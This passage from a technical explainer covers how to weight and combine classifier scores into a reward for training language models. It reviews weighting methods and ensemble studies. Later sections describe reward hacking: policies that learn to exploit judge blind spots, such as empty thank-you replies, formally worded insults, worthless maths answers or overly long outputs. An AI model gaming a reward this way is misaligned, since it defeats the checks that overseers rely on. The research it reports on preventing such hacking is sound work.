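Whichever formula combines the scores, someone has to decide how much each score counts. This decision depends on how much the property matters and how closely the classifier's score follows it. Deciding how much politeness matters compared with accuracy requires a value judgment, but a politeness classifier's error rate can be measured. When a single weight combines the two, it is hard to tell later why someone chose it.

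### Importance and reliability

Suppose the customer-support company decides that one point of support is worth two points of politeness. Testing the classifiers could not show that this weighting is wrong, because it is a judgment about what customers need.

To find out how much to trust the scores, the company asks reviewers to rate 300 replies on each property from 0 to 1. It then fits a line that predicts the reviewers' rating from the classifier's score. A slope of 0.5 means that when the score is 0.1 higher, the rating is only 0.05 higher on average. If the classifier's errors are unrelated to the true quality, then

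slope = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of errors)

The slope is 1 for a perfect classifier and approaches 0 as the errors grow. If each score carries information only about its own property, the best estimate of a reply's value weights each score by the importance of its property times the slope. The numbers here are invented.

| | Importance | Slope | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
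| Support | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Politeness | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The weights are almost equal, although the company cares twice as much about support. If it later buys a better support detector with a slope of 0.8, the support weight should rise to 1.6. Someone who knew only the old weights would have no reason to make that change. The policy also gains less from being accurate when the support weight is low, so improving the detector would be better than lowering the weight.

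Final weights can be hard to interpret. For example, Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on programming with a reward that adds seven scores.

| Score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Follows the required format | 0.05 |
| Has valid syntax | 0.05 |
| Compiles | 0.05 |
| Runs without errors | 0.25 |
| Passes every test | 0.60 |
| Resembles the structure of a reference solution | 0.30 |
| Runs fast, if it passes every test | 0.20 |

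The 0.60 weight on passing every test seems to reflect how important that is. The 0.30 for resembling the reference makes more sense as an estimate of how well resemblance predicts quality, or as a way to guide training when programs still fail, since users gain nothing from the resemblance itself. The three weights of 0.05 could mean that those checks matter little, or that almost every program passes them.

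The reward also counts one success several times. A program needs valid syntax to compile, must compile to run, and must run to pass the tests, so a passing program earns 0.95 from four related scores. This repetition is useful because it gives partial credit to programs that don't pass yet. The weights also ensure that a failing program can never outscore a passing one, since a failing program can earn at most 0.70.

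### Hand-setting and grid search

The simplest method is to choose weights by hand, train a policy, read its replies and adjust the weights. This suits judgments about how much each quality matters, as long as the developer remembers that in a weighted sum, a gain on one score can offset a loss on another, at a rate set by the weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on rewards built from checklists, points out that a reply can miss a critical item and make up the lost reward by satisfying easier ones.

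Suppose a checklist has one critical item with a weight of 3 and five easy items with a weight of 1 each. A reply that satisfies only the easy items earns 5 of the 8 points, while one that satisfies the critical item and one easy item earns 4. To ensure through weights alone that a reply satisfying the critical item always outscores one that misses it, the developer would have to give that item more than 5 points, and this minimum rises by 1 with each easy item added. Comparing pairs of replies like these is a better way to choose weights than asking whether 3 sounds right.

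A grid search tries many combinations of weights and keeps the one that does best on a test set. If the weights move in steps of 0.1 and add up to 1, there are 66 combinations for three scores and 8,008 for seven. Training a policy for each would usually cost too much, so a developer would test how well each combination ranks replies that people have already compared. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) warns that searching on a benchmark's own data risks leaking its answers into the reward, and that fitted weights often work poorly on new datasets.

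A search for weights can also produce the right ranking for the wrong reason. In the kettle example, the useful reply outscores the rude one only if the toxicity weight is larger than the support weight plus 1.5 times the politeness weight. A toxicity weight of 3 with support and politeness weights of 1 meets this condition, giving the useful reply 4.72 and the rude one 4.71. But the insult still lowers the rude reply's score by almost nothing, and the ranking depends on a difference of 0.02 between two toxicity scores.

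### Regression on human preferences

Regression chooses the weights that best predict which of two replies people preferred. For each pair, the developer subtracts one reply's scores from the other's and fits

P(first reply preferred) = sigmoid(w₁ · difference in score 1 + … + w_J · difference in score J)

*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) used this method with scores from a language model. The study had the model answer 13 questions about each reply, such as whether it was factual or too long, then standardized the answers and included the reply's length as well. This is evidence about a single model answering many questions, so the scores share even more lineage than those from most sets of ready-made classifiers.

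One advantage is that there are few weights to fit. Go and colleagues fitted two sets of weights on separate examples and found that the two rewards stayed consistent with each other once each set was fitted on more than about 500 examples. They then used best-of-16 selection and asked Claude 2 to compare the selected replies with randomly chosen ones. On HH-RLHF prompts, Claude preferred the selected reply 74% of the time when the scores came from the small model Flan-T5, and 59% of the time when the same model was trained directly as an ordinary reward model. On a second dataset the rates were 58% and 56%, too close to tell apart. They did not run a human evaluation.

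A fitted weight reflects both how much a quality matters to people and how reliably the model scores it. When GPT-3.5 scored the replies, the largest weights were on helpfulness (0.25), sufficient detail (0.24) and factuality (0.19). When Flan-T5 answered the same questions, the largest weight was on whether the reply considered the context (0.42). People's preferences were the same in both cases, so the weight on context was probably larger because Flan-T5's answers to that question were better at predicting which reply people chose, not because context had become more important.

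Regression weights also reflect what annotators rewarded, including answers whose flaws they overlooked. If they often missed factual errors, factuality gets a low weight, however much the developer cares about it.

Fitting the weights to labelers' ratings is less reliable when one of the classifiers learned from the same labelers. Suppose classifier A's score is q + b, where q is the true quality and b is the labelers' bias, and classifier B's score is q + u, where u is an unrelated error. If q, b and u are independent and have the same variance, the two classifiers are equally accurate, and the best weights for predicting q are 1/3 each. But the labelers' ratings are also q + b, so a regression on them gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0. Fitting to new examples from the same labelers would give the same weights.

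Correlated scores make individual weights unstable, too. In an ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.9 between two scores makes the standard error of each weight about 2.3 times as large as it would be without the correlation. The sum of their weights may be well determined even if the split between them is almost arbitrary, so the split doesn't show which property matters more.

### Choosing weights for each prompt

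Fixed weights may be too rigid, since safety matters more for a question about poisons than for an algebra problem. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that sets the weights separately for each prompt. It produces 19 scores, including helpfulness, honesty and code readability. A small gating network takes the model's internal representation of the prompt as input and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained this network on human and machine preferences while keeping the 19 scores fixed.

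Most of the scores rose with the length of the reply, and nonnegative weights cannot cancel a bias that the scores have in common. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of a verbosity score from each of the others:

adjusted score = score − λ · verbosity score

Each λ was chosen so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated replies. This removes an error that the classifiers share and that changing the weights could not remove. But it may also remove credit for useful detail, and the correlation could return when the policy writes replies unlike those in UltraFeedback.

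ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank pairs of replies, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on. This gain combines the effects of the 19 scores, the verbosity adjustment and the gate. Li and colleagues later measured the effect of a gate more closely by training one on ten safety scores. Its accuracy on RewardBench's safety tasks was 86.0%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. Safety tasks may not need much variation in the weights, so a gate could help more on a wider range of prompts.

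The gate's only input is the prompt, so the policy can't change the weights by changing its reply. But millions of parameters determine those weights, so nobody can justify them individually.

Five of the eight datasets used for ArmoRM's scores are also among the ten used for its gate. One of the five shared datasets is UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4. If GPT-4 consistently rated a kind of reply too high, the scores could reproduce that error, and the gate could then learn to favor the scores that do.

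### Weights based on the spread of scores

Li and colleagues propose a method, called ENCORE, that doesn't fit the weights to preferences at all. They asked Llama 3 70B to rate replies on ten safety rules, then calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings:

H = −Σ p(z) · log p(z)

Here p(z) is the share of replies that received the rating z. The entropy H is zero if every reply gets the same rating and highest if all the ratings are equally common. A rule's weight is proportional to exp(−H/τ), with τ = 2 by default, so a rule with entropy 1 higher than another's gets about 61% as much weight.

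The empirical justification is that, across the ten rules, those with higher entropy were worse at predicting which reply people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF, another dataset of safety preferences. Li and colleagues trained one reward model to predict all ten ratings and tested several ways of weighting them on RewardBench's safety tasks.

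| Weighting method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen rule | 76.4% |
| Random weights | 84.2% |
| Equal weights | 85.5% |
| Gating network | 86.0% |
| Entropy weights | 88.5% |

Random weights did almost as well as equal ones, so using all ten rules mattered more than their weights. Most of ENCORE's advantage over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On the other four, accuracy rose by at most 2 points.

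Entropy is a risky substitute for accuracy when weighting different classifiers in a reward. A detector that passes 99% of replies and flags 1% has an entropy of only 0.06, whether or not the flagged replies are bad. A classifier that spreads its scores evenly over five levels has an entropy of 1.61, so the detector gets 2.2 times as much weight, even though the five-level classifier could rank every reply correctly. Li and colleagues prove that a high-entropy rule gets almost no weight when weights are fitted to preferences, but their proof assumes that such a rule doesn't rate better replies higher, and high entropy alone doesn't imply that.

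The number of possible scores also matters. The method compares rules that one model rated in one format, but ready-made classifiers may output anything from a yes or no to a long decimal. When Li and colleagues treated the ratings as continuous, the correlation on HH-RLHF weakened to −0.66.

The entropies come from the same Llama ratings that trained the reward model. If Llama confidently makes the same mistake on a whole class of replies, its ratings may have low entropy, and the affected rule may gain weight. The formula also doesn't account for how important a rule is, so a rule about privacy could lose weight only because its ratings vary more.

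### Weights that change during training

During training, some scores approach their maximum while others still have room to improve. Two methods from 2026 shift weight toward the scores the policy can still learn from.

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, use the coefficient of variation, which is a score's standard deviation divided by its mean. In each training batch, a score's weight is its share of the total:

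w_k = CV_k / (CV₁ + … + CV_J)

If almost every reply scores 0.98 for being non-toxic, the remaining differences are probably noise, and the toxicity detector gets little weight. To set importance separately from this automatic adjustment, the developer can multiply each classifier's scores by a fixed priority, which doesn't change their coefficient of variation. However, the adjustment depends on how much the scores vary and doesn't measure whether that variation is accurate.

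In tool calling with two rule-based rewards, SAW raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32.6% to 33.5% when added to GRPO, and from 33.8% to 34.0% when added to GDPO. It did slightly better on summarization, but the same language-model judge supplied both the rewards and the evaluation. SAW depends on where a scale starts. If ratings from 1 to 5 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the coefficient of variation is 0.25. Renumbering the scale to run from 0 to 4 lowers the mean to 1 and doubles the coefficient to 0.5.

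Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, instead measure how close a score's average is to its maximum:

adjusted weight = w_k · (1 − s_k)^γ

w_k is the developer's chosen weight, s_k is the average score as a fraction of the possible range, and γ controls the strength of the adjustment. If politeness averages 0.95 and support averages 0.70, with equal starting weights and γ = 1, support ends up with six times the weight of politeness.

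One experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve short-answer mathematics problems, using rewards for correctness and length. Average accuracy was 49.9% with γ = 0.75, 47.4% with SAW and 42.6% with GDPO. The 2.5-point lead over SAW is uncertain, because both methods had only two or three training runs and the standard deviation between runs was about 2 points. The two adaptive methods, γ = 0.75 and SAW, also produced answers about 75% longer than GDPO's, so they traded some brevity for accuracy.

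Both methods assume the component scores are correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this assumption by setting the length reward to zero for a fixed share of replies, which makes the reward look less saturated and so increases its weight, although no reply has changed. With 30% of the rewards corrupted, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for their method with γ = 0.75, 2.3 for SAW and 5.9 for GDPO, which uses fixed weights. But DVAO, which also adapts its weights, lost 10.2 points. Each figure comes from a single run, and the errors were unrelated to the content of the replies, so the test doesn't cover blind spots.

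A score may also be below its maximum even though the policy should not try to raise it. Suppose the company's detector of unsupported claims marks down every statement of fact a little, so that even accurate replies average 0.85. As the toxicity and politeness scores approach 1, these methods shift more weight to this detector. The easiest way for the policy to gain the remaining 0.15 is to state fewer facts, which leads back to the empty reply. The methods use no information from outside the reward, so they treat this case the same as a real lack of support.

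### Why equal weights do not give equal influence

A developer without a good reason to prefer any score might weight them all equally. But, as with toxicity and politeness in the last section, whatever two overlapping scores have in common counts twice. Take three standardized scores, where the first two have a correlation of 0.9 and neither is correlated with the third. The variance of their sum is 3 + 2 × 0.9 = 4.8, so its standard deviation is 2.19. The sum's correlation with each score is then

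- for each of the overlapping scores: (1 + 0.9)/2.19 = 0.87
- for the separate score: 1/2.19 = 0.46

Checklists written by language models can contain extreme duplication. *ARCO* (2026), a paper on training agents with generated checklists, shows one with seven identical items and another with seven rewordings of one theme. But removing duplicates isn't always right. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a language model write criteria from several roles and deletes only exact repeats. It argues that if several roles independently produce similar criteria, those criteria may be important. This argument is weaker for ready-made classifiers, because the number that measure similar things usually reflects what other developers chose to build.

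Randomly removing individual items doesn't solve the problem either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random checklist items during training to make a reward harder to exploit. If three items express the same requirement and each independently has a 30% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 2.7% of the time. The paper therefore groups similar items and drops them together. A developer could treat overlapping classifiers the same way, giving the group one importance weight and dividing it among the members. When one item depends on another, as compiling depends on valid syntax, *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of those dependencies to adjust the scores before adding them.

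Scores can have unequal influence even when they don't overlap. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies checklists scored by a language-model judge. It defines an item's gain as the average score of replies that satisfy the item minus the average score of replies that don't. An item's influence on the expected reward is its weight times its gain, so an item the judge can barely assess has little influence at any ordinary weight.

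Fan and colleagues equalized the gains by using the true labels to rescale every item so that satisfying it added 1 to its score on average. But this made the rankings worse. With Mistral 7B as the judge, the share of reply groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because dividing a score by a small gain also magnifies its errors.

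A regression slope avoids this because it accounts for the errors. Suppose half the replies satisfy each of two items, and the errors in each item's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Gain | Multiplier that equalizes the gains | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 |

Equalizing the gains gives the weaker item four times the multiplier of the stronger one, while the slope gives it a smaller multiplier. Unequal influence may therefore be a rough but useful way to account for reliability. Before correcting the imbalance, a developer should find out why a score has so little influence.

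### Minimum-variance weights for one property

When several classifiers measure the same property, they are equally important, so the developer can choose their weights purely to reduce error. Let w be the vector of weights, which add up to 1, and Σ the covariance matrix of the classifiers' errors. The variance of the combined error is then wᵀΣw.

Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one classifier's error and the combined error. If two entries differ, moving a little weight from the classifier with the larger covariance to the one with the smaller covariance reduces the variance. At the minimum, all the entries must therefore be equal, which means that Σw is a multiple of **1**, the vector of ones. Solving for w gives

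w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)

The minimum variance is 1/(**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**). If the errors are uncorrelated, each classifier's weight is proportional to the inverse of its error variance. For two such classifiers with error variances of 1 and 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined variance is 0.8, compared with 1.25 for a plain average.

The improvement can be small when errors are correlated. Suppose three classifiers' errors each have a variance of 1 and the same correlations as the three scores above. If each overlapping classifier has weight a and the separate one has weight b, equal covariances require b = 1.9a, so the weights are about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.49. These weights reduce the error variance from 0.53 with equal weights to 0.49, which makes the typical error only about 4% smaller.

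The same weights would mean something different if the scores measured different properties. If they were calculated from the correlations between scores instead of errors, the weighted sum would correlate equally, at 0.70, with all three scores. The separate property would get almost half of the total weight because it doesn't overlap with the other two, even if users hardly cared about it.

The formula can also give negative weights. If two classifiers have error variances of 1 and 4 and an error correlation of 0.8, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. This is the best combination for estimating the quality of typical replies, but a policy trained on it could raise its reward by lowering the second classifier's score. Requiring nonnegative weights would drop that classifier.

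The developer needs labeled replies to estimate Σ. Random mistakes in the labels make every classifier look less accurate but don't bias the weights, because they add the same amount to every entry of Σ. Mistakes that the labels share with one classifier bias the weights in that classifier's favor. Weighting, like plain averaging, doesn't remove an error common to all the classifiers. Even with good labels, the gain is uncertain. In Kohli's panels of judges, weights based on measured correlations helped on one dataset and did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

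*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* tests aggregation rules directly, using best-of-K selection. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems. They used some problems to fit the aggregation rules and kept 120 for testing. Five judges scored every answer, each rule selected the answer with the highest combined score, and an exact check determined whether that answer was correct.

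| Aggregation rule | Correct selections out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE, which models the judges' shared preferences | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Minimum-variance weights | 13 |

No rule was distinguishable from the plain mean in correct selections. For the three rules with 13 correct selections, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.7 percentage points worse to 4.2 points better. The rules differed more in how far they overrated the answers they selected. Only minimum-variance weighting did no worse than the plain mean on that measure, and its small advantage could have been chance.

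Using several judges had a clearer benefit than weighting them well. The average of all five selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (interval 0.3 to 5.8 points).

The test covers one task and one weak model, which solved only 3% of the problems per attempt. For 59% of the problems, none of the 32 answers was correct, so no rule could have succeeded on them. The test could easily have missed a useful difference between the rules. The result also applies only to an ensemble measuring one property, so it doesn't support equal importance weights in a composite reward. Within a group of classifiers for one property, though, the plain mean is a reasonable default until labeled replies show that another rule works better.

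### What a written justification should contain

A written justification should let someone else check the weights and know when to change them. For each classifier, it should record:

- how important the property is, who decided this, and a few pairs of replies that illustrate the trade-off. With weights of 1.0 for support and 0.9 for politeness, a perfectly polite reply with no support for its claims scores 0.90. It outscores a curt reply with a support score of 0.85 and a politeness score of 0. Whoever set the importance should see that pair before training starts;
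- how reliable the classifier is, including the number and source of the labeled replies and the uncertainty of the estimate;
- where the data used to fit the weights came from, and whether the same people or models labeled the classifier's own training data;
- how much the score varies among replies to the same prompt, how it correlates with the other scores, and whether any double counting is deliberate;
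- how far the weight can move before the ranking of a fixed set of test replies changes. In the kettle example, the toxicity weight of 3 stops working at 2.5;
- what should prompt a new estimate, such as a new version of the classifier or a clear change in the policy's style.

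## How optimization exploits the errors that classifiers share

The error rates and weights discussed so far describe fixed sets of replies. Once a developer uses the reward for selection or training, the replies that matter are those with the highest scores, which are not a random sample. A reply can score high because it is good or because the classifiers overrate it, and optimization favors both kinds.

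### How selection magnifies a small error

Suppose 1 in 100 of the customer-support policy's drafts is an insult in formal language, like the reply about "any customer capable of reading the policy", and every classifier gives such drafts a top score. The error is tiny when averaged over all drafts, but best-of-16 selection returns an insult whenever at least one of the 16 drafts is an insult. The probability of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. With 100 drafts, it rises to about 63%.

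Errors in the other direction do much less harm. If the classifiers underrate 1% of the drafts, selection usually finds another good one.

Random errors have a similar effect. Suppose a draft's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with variance 1. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.77 × √2 = 2.50 points. Quality and error contribute equally to this lead because they have the same variance. On average, the selected draft is therefore 1.25 points better than a typical one and its score is 1.25 points too high, even though the errors average zero across all 16 drafts.

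### A bound on the overstatement

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on this effect. Call the selected reply's score minus its true quality the overstatement. Then

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

where v limits the spread of the combined score's errors. The proof assumes that:

- for a given prompt, the K drafts come from a known distribution, and the errors average zero over that distribution;
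- very large errors are no more common than they would be under a normal distribution with variance v. Formally, the combined error z satisfies E[exp(tz)] ≤ exp(t²v/2) for every number t;
- the classifiers are not too generous or too strict toward the prompt as a whole. If they are, that constant changes the overstatement by the same amount, but it doesn't change which draft wins.

The drafts don't have to be independent of each other. The proof uses the fact that the selected draft's error can't exceed the largest error among the K drafts. For any positive t,

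t · E[largest error] ≤ log E[exp(t · largest error)] ≤ log(sum of E[exp(tz)] over the K drafts) ≤ log K + t²v/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2 log K / v), which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, gives the bound.

For an average of judges with normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the mean error, which depends on the error correlation as described earlier. In the table, K = 16 and each judge has an error variance of 1. The last two columns show the expected values when quality is also normally distributed with variance 1.

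| Score used for selection | v | Bound on overstatement | Expected overstatement | Expected gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.35 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Four judges, error correlation 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.86 | 0.87 | 1.39 |
| Four judges, uncorrelated errors | 0.25 | 1.18 | 0.39 | 1.58 |
| A perfect judge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.77 |

The bound is loose here. When Afrin and Shihab simulated this situation with up to eight judges and 32 drafts, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

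The bound also shows how much more search an ensemble allows. If n is the effective number of judges, then v = 1/n, and the bound for Kⁿ drafts is the same as the bound for one judge and K drafts. With one judge and 16 drafts, the bound is 2.35. Four uncorrelated judges reach that bound at 16⁴ = 65,536 drafts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the four judges are equivalent to only 1.6 uncorrelated ones and reach it at about 84 drafts.

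For rare, large errors, v can be much larger than the ordinary variance. Suppose the error is 1 for the insults in the first example and 0 for every other draft. The variance is 0.0099, and using it as v in the formula with K = 100 gives 0.30. But selection returns an insult 63% of the time, so the expected error is 0.63. A developer who measured only the variance would therefore underestimate the expected error from this blind spot by more than half.

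### Why reinforcement learning can break the assumptions

Best-of-K selection leaves the policy unchanged, so the errors on its drafts have the same distribution however many drafts the developer takes. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, and when an update makes overrated replies more common, the errors no longer average zero and an earlier estimate of v no longer applies. The policy may also start writing replies unlike those the classifiers were trained on. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors meet the same conditions at every step. They warn that these conditions can fail when a policy is trained against the classifiers.

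Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze how the problem can reinforce itself. They consider a checker that accepts or rejects each reply and never rejects a correct one. The average reward is then the share of replies it accepts. Suppose it accepts 50% of replies and 10% of those are wrong, so 45% of all replies are correct. Later it accepts 60%, but 30% of those are wrong. The average reward has risen from 0.50 to 0.60, while the share of correct replies has fallen from 45% to 42%.

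Let f be the share of accepted replies that are wrong. For each group of replies (correct, wrongly accepted and rejected), let s be the gradient of the group's log-probability, meaning the change in the policy's parameters that makes the group more likely fastest. Moya and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of training with exact gradients, f grows whenever

(s_wrong − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_rejected) + f · ‖s_wrong − s_correct‖² > 0

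The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct replies over rejected ones also favors wrongly accepted replies over correct ones. It can also be negative, which slows or reverses the growth. The second term is never negative and gets larger as f rises, because wrong replies then contribute more to each update. A small problem can therefore speed up its own growth, but this won't always happen because the gradients also change during training.

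The KL penalty limits how far optimization can exploit the classifiers' shared errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives an exact formula for how much quality the optimal policy loses because of errors in its reward. The errors enter through exp(error/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, so weakening the penalty magnifies them exponentially. The table applies the earlier example, a reply scored 0.5 too high, to a reward that averages four classifiers. Its entries show how many times too likely the optimal policy makes such replies, relative to correctly scored ones.

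| Classifiers that overrate the reply | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | 1.9 | 12 |
| All four | 12 | 22,000 |

With β = 0.2, averaging four classifiers reduces the effect of an error in one of them from a factor of 12 to a factor of 1.9. Making the penalty four times weaker raises the factor back to 12. If all four classifiers share the error, averaging does not reduce its effect.

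### Which blind spots a policy finds

Training can reinforce an overrated reply only if the policy writes it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how much this matters by training a small model on mathematics problems with a language-model judge as its only reward. Before training, they measured how often the policy wrote each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted each kind. The product of these two rates predicts how often each kind will earn a reward at the start of training.

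The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs. The kind of answer it exploited first had the highest product in all 12, but was the kind the judge accepted most often in only six. A judge's accuracy was also a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. Of two related judges, the policy exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in only one run.

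All the exploitation happened on hard problems. GRPO gives a rewarded reply a larger advantage when fewer replies in its group are rewarded. If one reply in eight is accepted, its advantage is 2.47, but if six are accepted, each gets 0.54. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that fools the judge may be the only one rewarded.

The base policy wrote such answers so rarely that Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its fine-tuning data. Without them, they saw no exploitation within 300 training steps. Their results therefore predict which of several available flaws a policy will exploit first, but not how long an ordinary policy would take to discover one.

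In the customer-support example, suppose the policy writes an empty thank-you in 5% of its drafts and a formal insult in 0.01%, and the reward overrates both. In a batch of 256 replies, the policy writes about 13 empty replies, but it writes an insult only about once in 39 batches. It will probably learn to write empty replies first. The insult could still become a problem later, because in some of Lyu and colleagues' runs another kind of answer replaced the first one, and the judge accepted the new kind more often. In an ensemble, a blind spot that all members share raises the average reward more than a blind spot in only one member, so long training may gradually favor the shared ones.

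According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), reinforcement learning amplifies exploits that work on many prompts and suppresses those that work on few, because every prompt updates the same parameters. For example, a polite evasion can be given in reply to any question, but a false statement about kettles helps with only a few.

### Early experiments with ensembles

The experiments on whether ensembles prevent these failures used reward models and language-model judges, with one important exception that used classifiers of factual consistency. The first results were discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement within an ensemble reveals where its members are wrong. They fine-tuned several copies of one pretrained language model to predict which of two summaries people preferred, giving each copy a new random final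 layer and a different random selection of the training data.

Gleave and Irving first used disagreement among an ensemble's members to choose 4,096 comparisons for people to label. A reward model trained on these comparisons was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen ones. They then replaced the human labels with labels from a model whose exact probabilities they knew, so they could measure the ensemble's error directly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because all of them came from one pretrained model. They didn't train a policy against the ensemble, so their result is more about how well disagreement signals error than about how well the ensemble works as a reward.

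Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported a much more positive result in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the synthetic setup of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judgment. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and labeled pairs of replies to 46,000 prompts. In one version, they reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then trained five reward models of 44 million parameters each on the same data, changing only the random seed.

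The ensembles combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-K selection from up to 12,500 drafts per prompt, they improved the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. The minimum and the disagreement penalty showed no overoptimization, but the plain mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

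PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without any notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality.

The study's setup probably favored ensembles. Random label errors don't teach five models the same wrong rule, whereas real annotators may consistently prefer, say, longer answers. The study also used the gold model to measure quality, so any bias the five models learned from it counted as correct. The study shows that an ensemble can remove errors caused by random noise and small training differences, but the study could hardly have detected errors that all five models learned from the labels.

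### Separate pretraining and the errors that remained

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion directly, using real human preferences. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial parameters and their sample of the pretraining data. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

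The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and writing factually consistent summaries of news articles. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human preferences. Those for the third were classifiers trained on an existing dataset to judge whether one text follows from another, so they are the closest to a reward built from ready-made classifiers.

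The 25 models performed similarly on ordinary test data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on the Reddit task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one model chose the best of many replies, models with different pretraining scored its choices much lower than it did. Models from the same pretraining run scored those choices higher than the differently pretrained models did, because they shared part of the first model's error. Two models with different pretraining chose different replies from the same 16 drafts more than half the time. During reinforcement learning, the models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's replies, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

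Eisenstein and colleagues then compared single reward models with ensembles of five. The table shows results for best-of-64 selection on the Reddit task with the largest models. A win means an even larger reward model preferred the selected summary to an ordinary one from the starting policy.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
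| Five with separate pretraining | 90% |

Ensembles with separate pretraining eliminated about a third of the single model's losses, and those with shared pretraining eliminated about a seventh. The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so Eisenstein and colleagues also had PaLM 2, a general language model, compare the summaries. PaLM 2 also preferred the summaries chosen with separate pretraining. On the dialogue task, both kinds of ensemble beat single models, but PaLM 2's comparisons showed no significant difference between the two kinds.

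In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's scores sometimes fell even as the reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. PaLM 2 detected more of these failures than the evaluator, which was trained on the same data as the reward models. This suggests that the evaluator shared some of their errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined what the policies had learned to write, and found five changes that ensembling didn't prevent:

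- On the dialogue task, the share of replies written as lists rose to about half with the ensemble, and with three of its five members used alone. Lists made up only about 8% of the replies in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest sequence they had in common with the original post doubled too.
- Training for factual consistency made news summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers.

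People had preferred replies with lists about as often as they had rejected them, so a developer who searched the preference data for a bias toward lists would not have found one. Eisenstein and colleagues think that the policy began producing replies very different from the training examples, and that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction on those replies. Disagreement within an ensemble is most useful near its training data and can be misleadingly small far from it.

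The news summaries failed in a different way, by leaving out information, which the reward didn't measure. A summary with no numbers contains no wrong numbers, so a factual-consistency classifier can be right to score it highly. On this task, ensembles improved the results only slightly, and separate pretraining made little difference. Buying more detectors of unsupported claims likewise wouldn't help the customer-support company with the empty reply, because they wouldn't measure the missing information.

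### Averaging the models instead of their scores

Running five reward models takes five times as much compute as running one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoided this by combining several reward models into one. They fine-tuned the models from the same pretrained model, varying the settings and the order of the data, and then averaged each parameter across them.

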